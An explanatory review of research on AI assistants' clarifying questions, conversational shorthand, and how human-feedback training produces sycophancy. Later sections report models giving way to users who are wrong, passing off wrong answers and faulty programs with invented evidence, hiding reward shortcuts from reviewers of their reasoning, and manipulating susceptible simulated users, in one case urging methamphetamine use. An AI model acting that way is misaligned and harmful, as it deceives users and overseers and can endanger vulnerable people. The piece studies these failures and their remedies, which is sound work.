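Suppose a builder asks for "the good slab". The assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that this means the grey one and a 30% chance that it means the white one. Bringing the wrong slab costs 1 and asking a question costs 0.1. Fetching the grey slab without asking costs 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 on average. Asking costs 0.1 if the answer settles the matter, so the assistant should ask. In general, a question pays when

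(probability that the best guess is wrong) × (cost of a wrong guess) > cost of the question

With these penalties, the assistant should ask unless it is at least 90% sure. A robot in an assistance game weighs waiting against acting in much the same way. But the question has to distinguish between the two readings. "Do you want a slab?" would incur the same 0.1 penalty and leave the assistant with the same 0.3 risk as before. In writing, the assistant can also answer for both readings. If someone asks how heavy the good slab is, giving both weights may take less of their time than a clarifying question would. This is impractical with twenty readings.

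Raters who judge single replies can't see what answer a clarifying question would lead to. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this is why models so often guess what users mean. For example, raters might compare a full answer about the grey slab with the reply "Grey or white?" If 70% of them also take "the good slab" to mean the grey one and prefer the answer, while the rest prefer the question, the answer wins 70% of the comparisons. A Bradley–Terry reward model would then score the guess about 0.85 higher than the question. Training would make guessing more common, although asking would burden users a third as much.

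### Fewer checks than people make

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, counted three kinds of move that build common ground. A clarification question checks what someone meant, a follow-up question asks for more, and an acknowledgement signals understanding. They took 100 conversations from each of three collections, on emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity. For each turn by the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write its own version. GPT-4 then labelled both versions.

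In one lesson, a student described being the leader of a class as "like the president or mayor", and the teacher checked what the student meant by asking "Oh, like a head girl?" GPT-3.5 instead congratulated the student and moved on. On average, the model's turns were 77.5% less likely than people's to contain one of the three moves. In the emotional support conversations, people asked follow-up questions in 28% of their turns and clarification questions in 3%, while the model asked follow-up questions in 11% and never asked for clarification.

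The researchers also tested whether preference training was responsible. They trained Mistral 7B first on demonstrations and then with DPO. The demonstrations had no clear effect, but as DPO continued, the model's agreement with people about where each kind of move belonged kept falling. Follow-up questions fell from 20% of turns to 16%, while clarification questions and acknowledgements did not fall. The preferences in this experiment were machine-generated. In a second group of models, trained on people's judgements, DPO reduced the frequency of the moves by 12% on average and agreement with people by 43%.

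One likely reason is that, in the preference data used for Mistral, 13.8% of preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of rejected ones. This difference is consistent with the explanation that raters see only one exchange, but it doesn't show that the rejected questions were good.

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied real conversations with OpenAI's models, from WildChat and Microsoft's Bing Chat. Users asked for clarification in 6% of their turns, and the models did so in 2% of theirs. Users also made about 16 times as many follow-up requests as the models did.

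In comparison conversations where a person played the assistant, that person also asked for clarification in only 2% of turns, so a low rate is not in itself a failure, although the tasks were not identical. It is more worrying that models gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for people playing the assistant, and that users corrected the assistant or restated their request in about 23% of their turns with models, compared with 7% with people. In WildChat, the chance that a user would need to do this was 12% at the start of a conversation and 30% just after they had done it once. Early misunderstandings may lead to later ones, but some requests are also harder from the beginning.

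Shaikh and colleagues then built a test called RIFTS from 1,740 opening messages. They trained a small model to predict from the message alone whether the user would later have to correct, clarify or follow up. If the model predicted this, a reply passed only if it contained the appropriate kind of question. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from choosing at random. They nearly always passed when no question was needed, but only 2% of the time when one was. Using a similar predictor to choose what kind of question Llama 3.1 8B should ask raised its score to 54%.

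The test probably makes the models look worse than they are. It treats "What causes tailbone pain?" as needing clarification, but a list of common causes would be a useful reply. The predictor that chose the messages was also only moderately accurate, and the successful fix relied on the same kind of predictor.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

A model that never asks questions could still do well if it made good use of what users volunteer. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, using 600 instructions for tasks such as writing code, solving arithmetic problems and summarizing documents. They split each instruction into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn.

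In one problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour and needs 60, but two melt every 15 minutes. The simulated user first asks how long Jay will take to get ready and gives the numbers later. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will probably say three hours. The right answer is five hours, because eight snowballs melt every hour.

All 15 models did worse when the instructions came in pieces over several turns, with an average drop of 39%. Models that received all the pieces in one message kept about 95% of their original performance, so splitting the text had not destroyed information. Performance fell even when the instructions were split over only two turns. The two models that reasoned at length before replying did no better than the rest.

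The researchers ran each conversation ten times to see whether the models had become less able or less consistent. Scores in a model's best runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. The models tended to propose a full solution too early, fill in missing details with assumptions, and then build on their own wrong attempts. They also gave too much weight to the first and last turns.

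Repeating at every turn everything the user had said so far helped somewhat. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59% when it got the instruction in pieces, 65% when the pieces were also repeated this way, and 93% when it got the full instruction at once. So a model can use context poorly even when it has everything it needs.

Laban and colleagues call their simulation idealized because the user always supplies all the necessary information eventually, so they think real conversations may go worse. But a real user who saw "three hours" might immediately object that the snowballs were melting, instead of supplying the next fact. The experiment is better evidence about how models handle information given piecemeal than about how often people fail to get what they want.

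### Rewarding a reply for what happens next

Zhang and colleagues trained models to ask by judging each question on the answer it eventually led to. Their method works like this:

1. Take a question to which different people have given different acceptable answers, and create one simulated user who wants each answer.
2. Have the model write six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
3. Let each simulated user respond to each clarifying question, and have a second model give that user a final answer.
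4. Score each of the seven replies by the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted. If a question and the direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.
5. Use DPO to make the better replies more probable.

In the slab example, a guess would score 70% and a good question 100%. If raters instead saw the whole conversation and then voted, the guess could still win by 70 to 30, because most of them would have got the grey slab anyway, without the delay of a question.

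The researchers measured success with F1, which combines the share of wanted answers that a model gives with the share of its answers that are wanted. A version of Llama 3 that always asked a question scored 31.5 after training on demonstrations. It scored 30.9 after further training with an ordinary reward model, which rated each question without using its outcome. The new method raised the score to 36.5, which supports the idea that judging single exchanges is a poor way to teach a model to ask good questions.

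Asking questions also improved the answers when only one answer was correct. This may be because the simulated users knew the answer they were looking for and could give hints, even though Zhang and colleagues removed any response that contained the answer. A real person who asks a factual question can't give such hints. Learning when to ask was harder than learning what to ask. A version of Llama 2 that chose when to ask scored 24.3, compared with 23.4 for asking equally often at random.

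Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended this idea to longer conversations. For each possible reply, their software simulates several ways in which the conversation might continue, with GPT-4o-mini playing a user who has a particular goal. The reward for the reply is

average of R(conversation so far + reply + simulated continuation)

where

R = success at the task − min(λ × number of tokens, 1) + interactivity

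The middle term penalizes conversations that take a lot of reading and writing, with λ setting how much each token counts. An AI judge scores interactivity from 0 to 1. A question receives no reward by itself, but it can receive a high reward if the simulated user's answer leads to a better result. Looking two turns ahead worked well without requiring too much computation during training.

The researchers used these rewards to train Llama 3.1 8B, then compared the trained model with the original and with one they had only instructed to ask questions. In simulated conversations, the trained model performed the tasks 18.5% better than the best alternative. The absolute gains were modest. It produced working code in 13% of cases instead of 11%, and correct mathematics in 16.5% instead of 12.5%. Interactivity rose by 46%, but training had directly rewarded a similar score.

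The test with people is more convincing. Wu and colleagues had 201 people each write a blog post, story or personal statement with one of the three models. People who used the trained model reported 17.6% higher satisfaction and spent 10.4% less time than those who used the original. One participant said its questions raised things "you never thought of", which suggests a good question can help people decide what they mean as well as express it. Everyone had to continue for at least eight turns, though, so the study doesn't show whether someone in a hurry would put up with the questions.

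### Asking too much

Making a model ask more questions is easy. When the 2023 study instructed GPT-3.5 to ask where necessary, its follow-up questions rose from 11% to 42% of turns, compared with 28% for people. But it still asked at different moments from the human supporters, and its clarification questions matched theirs less often than chance would predict. In the CollabLLM study, people using the model that was only instructed to ask took longer than people using either of the other models. One person using it complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over."

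Training reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Wu and colleagues also tested their model on questions about a text, which other researchers had labelled as ambiguous or clear. The trained model asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model, but also on about 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. With the penalties in the slab example, each extra question about an ambiguous request reduces the total penalty by 0.2, and each unnecessary question adds 0.1. The trained model would therefore be the better choice if more than about a fifth of requests were ambiguous, assuming its questions worked.

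Questions have another drawback that these numbers don't measure. In both of their studies, Shaikh and colleagues warn that a model's questions can prompt people to reveal sensitive information it didn't need.

### Teaching models to use shorthand

Two research groups have trained models to shorten their descriptions as people do. Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, took examples from 2,000 television scripts, using software that finds repeated references to the same thing. When a character referred to something again, they trained the model to choose the script's shorter phrase over repeating the longer original. They trained it to choose the longer phrase at the first mention, because a model that starts with shorthand will confuse its partner. The model also learned to insert a special marker before referring again to anything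 it had already mentioned.

Hua and colleagues tested the models in a game they had not trained on, where the speaker had to describe an everyday object such as a dustpan without using its name. Over six rounds, the trained models shortened their messages by up to 26%, and the listener identified the objects more accurately. The listener was another model, so this doesn't yet show that people would understand the shorter messages.

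Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, used simulated games instead of scripts. The speaker model received four images and the history of the game, and wrote four descriptions of one image. A listener model then picked an image for each description. They trained the speaker to prefer the shortest description that led the listener to the right image over every longer one and every one that failed.

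People then played as listeners. With photographs, the trained speaker's messages became 41% shorter over a game while success rose by 16%. With tangrams, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. People also responded faster to this speaker than to models trained or adapted without regard to length. A speaker trained only to succeed made its messages 7% longer over the game, and one trained only to be brief was harder to understand.

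Stöpler and colleagues' summarizing model saved space by dropping words like "the", whereas Vaduguru and colleagues' speaker model shortened a description after its partner had seen a longer one. The speaker model's parameters didn't change during the game. It had learned in training to use the history it shared with a partner, and that history differed from partner to partner. However, the human listener could only click on an image and couldn't ask a clarifying question such as "Which kite?"

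Other models still lacked this ability in 2026. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of AI agents with pairs of people in a tangram game. The people shortened their descriptions and adopted each other's names for the figures, while the agents' descriptions stayed long. Each agent used nearly the same words as its partner, but agents artificially paired from different games overlapped just as much, so the similarity didn't come from playing together. The agents still succeeded at the game, but a person playing with one would have more to read.

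*TRACE* (2026) cites a similar 2025 result from Zhao and Conwell, who tested five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Pairs of people improved from 78% to 96% accuracy over six rounds, while pairs of models formed no comparable conventions.

It is less clear whether models have caught up in asking questions. The counts from 2023 and 2025 are from models now several generations old. In 2026, Sharma and colleagues' interviewees still reported that assistants rarely asked helpful questions, but 16 interviews can't show how often the newest models ask, or how often they should.

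## Where human feedback misleads

A model can understand a question perfectly and still tell the person asking what they want to hear, at the expense of what is true or useful. Researchers call this sycophancy. If people reward such answers, training on their feedback teaches the model to give more of them.

In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Casper, Davies and colleagues sorted many problems with RLHF, including sycophancy, by where they arise. People may give poor feedback, or developers may have asked the wrong people. The reward model may learn to reward the wrong things even from good feedback. The policy may then find bad replies that score well. Casper and colleagues also separated problems that better versions of RLHF might solve from fundamental ones that need a different method. Researchers have since tried remedies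 for most of these problems, with mixed results.

### Agreeing with users who are wrong

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that had learned from human feedback. In one conversation, GPT-4 correctly said that China was the largest producer of rice in 2020. When the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", GPT-4 apologized and changed its answer to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when challenged like this. If a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. The assistants also praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it.

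To find out whether raters had encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's preference data. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and used the features to predict which reply people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. But no single feature changed the probability of a preference by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful replies.

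Sharma and colleagues then tested Claude 2's reward model on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored above the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply scored higher 45% of the time. The test was severe because each agreeing reply was the best of 4,096 attempts. Crowd workers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. They had not stated the misconceptions themselves and couldn't look anything up, so at least some of their errors came from not knowing the answer rather than from liking agreement.

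### How a small bias grows

Suppose a user is mistaken, and 60% of raters prefer a reply that agrees to one that corrects the mistake. A Bradley–Terry reward model learns to score the agreeing reply about 0.41 higher. A policy that only maximizes this reward agrees every time, although 40% of raters preferred the correction. A penalty for moving away from the starting model, weighted by β, reduces this effect. With β at 0.25, a model that began by agreeing with 20% of mistaken users ends up agreeing with 56% of them. If only 40% of raters had preferred agreement, the same training would have reduced the rate from 20% to about 5%.

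Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a general version of this. For a given request from a mistaken user, ideal training makes agreement more common exactly when

average of exp(r/β) over agreeing replies > average of exp(r/β) over correcting replies

Both averages are over replies from the starting model. When training is light (large β), the condition depends on which kind of reply has the higher average reward. When training is heavier, a few replies with very high rewards can matter more. Suppose every correction earns 1, and agreeing replies earn 0 except for the one in twenty that are very persuasive, which earn 3. If the starting model agrees half the time, training with β at 1 reduces agreement to 42%, but training with β at 0.5 raises it to 74%. A developer who tested only the lightly trained version would conclude that the reward discourages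 sycophancy.

Shapira and colleagues also measured how often publicly available reward models score agreement above correction. They took questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with the models. Agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others. This helps explain why Sharma and colleagues found that optimizing against Claude 2's reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others.

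Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when a reply agrees with a mistaken user. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making agreement more common. In the 60% example it is 0.41, just enough to cancel the raters' bias. They haven't tested this version, but they cite 2024 experiments in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. To apply the penalty, software must detect both that the user is wrong and that the reply agrees, which it may be able to do only by leaving something out. Software that could reliably detect when users are wrong could instead be used to reward truth directly.

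Shapira and colleagues also suspect that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the request judges the replies, because that person may believe the misconception it contains. Real users would be better than InstructGPT's labellers at judging whether the model understood a request, since they know what they meant, but they may be worse at judging whether it should have agreed with them.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compares three collections of human preferences, counting agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim called for correction or qualification. In Chatbot Arena, where users vote on replies to their own requests, raters faced with an invalid moral or interpersonal claim chose the more agreeable reply 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment, which samples annotators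 from five countries, they chose it 2.3 points less often. This fits the suspicion that users favor agreement when judging replies to their own requests, but the collections also differ in their instructions and in the replies on offer. Over all requests that contained a claim, the margin in favor of the more agreeable reply was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, 1.5 in Community Alignment and 10.6 in the Anthropic data that Sharma and colleagues had used, and much of that preference was for agreeing with users who were right.

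### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

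Before the launch, the new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. The user trial relied on thumbs ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use, so it had much the same weakness as the new reward, because both count a reply as a success when the user enjoys being told they are right.

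The release reached everyone on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough problems to change the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model. It promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to let experts' misgivings block a release even when the metrics are good.

This is unusually direct evidence that approval from real users can mislead a developer about a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It is weaker evidence about the thumbs ratings in particular, because several things changed at once, and OpenAI gives no measurements and calls its explanation an early assessment.

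Sycophancy also continued after the withdrawal. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which people discussed decisions with GPT-4o or the later GPT-5.2. An AI judge found agreement and flattery on average across 30 tasks, but the averages combine both models, so they don't show whether the later one had improved.

### Which stage of training is to blame

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models for sycophancy before and after preference training, using copies their developers had released after each training stage. Researchers have often blamed preference training for sycophancy without testing the earlier stages. Three tests covered giving up correct answers, echoing opinions and taking the user's side in personal matters. After learning from demonstrations, but before any preference training, each model already had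 at least 92% of the sycophancy score it had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that different sycophantic behaviours arise at different stages of training. They compared 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions. Models with only pretraining already leaned towards an answer that someone in the prompt had endorsed, and they leaned further for a professor than for a stranger who was usually wrong. Some such deference is sensible. These models mostly kept a correct answer when the user merely objected to it, but every version with later training gave way more often. Even among the fifth of their answers that they held most firmly, the released models abandoned between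 6% and 52%.

Counting how often a model changes its answer can also be misleading. Yao and colleagues measured separately how far a suggestion moved a model and how large a lead its original answer had. Later training made the leads much larger, so a model could change its answer less often while giving the user's suggestion just as much weight. Larger leads also make wrong answers harder to correct, which is a drawback in a model that is supposed to learn from users.

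Neither study rules out human approval as a cause of sycophancy, because developers often use demonstrations written by other models, which may already have had preference training. In one model family that Yao and colleagues tested, giving way to objections peaked after training on demonstrations and then fell with preference training, while in another it rose at every stage. Developers therefore need to check both their demonstrations and their preference data for sycophancy. Both studies mainly used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not hold for the largest models.

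Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't automatically prevent sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected values, such as empathy and social harmony, that were likely to make a judge favour sycophantic replies. They trained a small model with rubrics that emphasized these values and compared it with models whose rubrics played them down. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher with the emphasized values. Values picked at random raised it in some cases and lowered it in others. A developer can therefore introduce the bias by writing a rubric that emphasizes kindness, but can also find it by reading and testing the rubric, which is harder to do with human raters' unstated preferences.

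### Wrong answers that persuade

Raters who want the truth can still reward a falsehood if they can't recognize it. In 2024, Wen and colleagues gave people between three and ten minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about a long text, or computer programs it wrote. After RLHF, people approved of more of the model's work, but the work wasn't correct any more often. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. The model had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the tests people tried.

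Nobody had trained the model to deceive. But a model can earn approval by learning to give answers that look right, which is sometimes easier than learning to give correct ones. More time would have helped these raters, but some work is too difficult for a rater to judge however long they spend. Casper and colleagues treat this as a fundamental limit of relying on people's unaided judgement.

One remedy is to have a model help the rater find flaws. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues found that people noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries when a model pointed out possible ones. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues trained a model to criticize computer code, and reviewers preferred its criticisms of naturally occurring errors to those of human experts 63% of the time. The model also reported problems that didn't exist, but people working with it did so less than the model alone.

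In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge picks the more convincing one. The hope is that exposing a lie is easier than defending it. Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. People chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. Kenton and colleagues tried a wider range of tasks the same year, with weaker models as judges. The judges did better with debate than with a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. But when the debaters had no text that the judge lacked, judges did not consistently do better with debate than alone. Debate has therefore worked best when a debater can quote a fact that the judge lacks. The evidence that it helps is weaker when the judge lacks the skill to follow the argument.

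Checking the outcome, for example by running a program's tests, avoids persuasion altogether. This is the strongest of the three remedies where it applies, but there is no such test for most advice, and a model can learn to pass a test without doing the task.

### Pursuing a reward too far

Reward models add errors of their own. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that they often learn features that accompany people's approval rather than those that cause it. If careful replies tend to be long, for example, a reward model may learn to value length. This does little harm while the policy writes ordinary replies, since the long ones are more careful on average, but it does more once training has produced replies that are long and careless.

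In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how this harm develops. They would have needed a huge number of human judgements, so they let a large reward model stand in for people and treated its scores as the truth. Smaller reward models learned from its judgements, and a policy then trained to satisfy one of the smaller models. The smaller model's score kept rising as training went on, but the true score rose, levelled off and fell. Under reinforcement learning it followed the curve

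R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

Here *d* is the distance from the starting model, measured as the square root of the KL divergence, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the reward model. The true score peaks where log d = a/b − 1. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.5, the curve looks like this:

| Distance from the starting model | 1 | 2.7 | 5 | 7.4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score, relative to the start | 1.00 | 1.36 | 0.98 | 0 | −1.5 |

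At a distance of 7.4, the policy is no better than when it started, although the reward it was trained on is still rising. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak true score. The KL penalty didn't improve the true score at a given distance, so it worked much like stopping early. Stiennon and colleagues had seen the same rise and fall when people judged summaries, so the effect isn't limited to simulated raters. But the curve includes only the reward model's errors. If people prefer a flattering answer, their ratings may keep improving while the advice gets worse.

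Another remedy is to train several reward models and use the lowest of their scores. Coste and colleagues found in 2023 that such conservative methods almost eliminated the decline when a program picked the best of many replies. Eisenstein and colleagues found the same year that the models often share errors, which a policy can still exploit. Christiano and colleagues collected new judgements as the policy changed, which can correct shared errors if people notice them.

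Beuls and Van Eecke argue that any reward for communication can be gamed. Success in ordinary conversation depends on what both people wanted and understood, which no program can observe directly. A designer therefore has to reward some visible sign of success, such as a good rating or a user who stops complaining, and a capable learner may learn to produce that sign without communicating successfully.

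This is a good reason not to expect a perfect reward, but it doesn't show that imperfect ones are useless. Gao and colleagues' policy improved a great deal before it got worse. People also learn to communicate, even though they can mislead one another by nodding when they haven't understood. But a child who wants milk doesn't get it from a parent who only seems to have understood, whereas a model can earn its full reward by only seeming to understand.

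### Shortcuts that go unmentioned

Training can teach a model to stop mentioning bad behaviour without stopping the behaviour. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's safety report on its model Gemini 4 Argon. Google looked for shortcuts (ways of earning the reward that the designers didn't intend) in a small run that trained a model partly on the reasoning it writes before answering.

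Over the run, the model's use of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Features of the model's solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the pressure on its reasoning probably caused the model to mention them less.

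The run did not contribute to any released model and did not test human raters, but human raters could easily have the same effect. They are likely to prefer a confidently stated guess to the same guess accompanied by "I couldn't get the calculation to work, so I guessed." Training on that preference discourages the admission more directly than the guessing.

Developers can avoid this by not rewarding or penalizing the written reasoning during training. This preserves evidence they can use to find shortcuts, though it doesn't by itself prevent them. The evidence is less useful if models can work out more without writing it down, as Lindsey reports of Claude Mythos 5.2.

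### Users who are easily led

In a 2024 study, Williams and colleagues trained models directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, in conversations such as therapy sessions and requests for advice. The models learned to manipulate users who gave better ratings when manipulated. In one conversation, a model encouraged a recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through a hard week at work.

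When only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible to manipulation, the models still learned to recognize them from what they wrote, and behaved properly with everyone else. A policy can do this because it chooses a reply for each conversation separately. Manipulating the 2% raises the total reward, and treating the other 98% well doesn't lower it. The average rating then looks excellent, and a tester who reads 100 random conversations should expect to see only two with manipulation.

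Adding conversations from ordinary safety training sometimes helped, as did using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In other cases the models switched to subtler manipulation. Standard tests of sycophancy often missed the problem because they didn't contain the cues that set it off. Since the users were simulated, the study shows what this kind of training can produce, but not how often this happens in real products. Real users would probably also be harder for a model to read. Still, a model can use the same cues to work out what a person means or to win that person's approval, and a thumbs-up rewards both uses equally.

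### Raters who disagree

Some disagreements between raters aren't errors. Training can impose the majority's taste on nearly everyone, but it can also go against the majority. Suppose a model can give a short answer, a detailed answer, or the same detailed answer with a spelling mistake. Sixty percent of raters prefer them in that order. The other 40% like detail so much that they rank the short answer last, behind the misspelt one.

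Suppose raters compare three replies: one short, one detailed and one misspelt. If they compare every pair equally often, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks the replies by their total share of wins. The short reply beats each of the others 60% of the time, for a total of 1.2. The detailed reply beats the short one 40% of the time and the misspelt one every time, for a total of 1.4. The detailed reply therefore gets the highest reward, although most raters prefer the short one. Without the misspelt reply, the short one would have won. In 2023, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved that ordinary preference learning combines conflicting preferences in this way, which voting theorists call a Borda count. They proposed predicting a range of scores for each reply instead of one, so that developers can at least see where people disagree.

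Agreement among raters isn't proof of quality either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters' working conditions can affect all their judgements in the same way, so discarding judgements that raters disagree on won't remove the bias. Recruiting a wider range of people may help more. Of the three collections that Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied, Community Alignment had the smallest overall preference for agreeable replies, though they can't separate the effect of its raters from that of its questions. Even with wider recruitment, someone must still decide how to weigh groups that want different things.

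After withdrawing its GPT‑4o update, OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that no single default personality could suit the 500 million people then using ChatGPT each week. Adapting the model to each person instead brings back the risk of sycophancy. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching user profile directly before a request, inappropriate agreement across 14 models rose by about 7 percentage points. An earlier conversation that revealed someone's personality and views also increased it, even when that person wasn't the current user, whereas a long neutral text slightly reduced it. Developers who add a memory of the user to help a model interpret requests therefore need to test separately whether the model has become less likely to correct that user.
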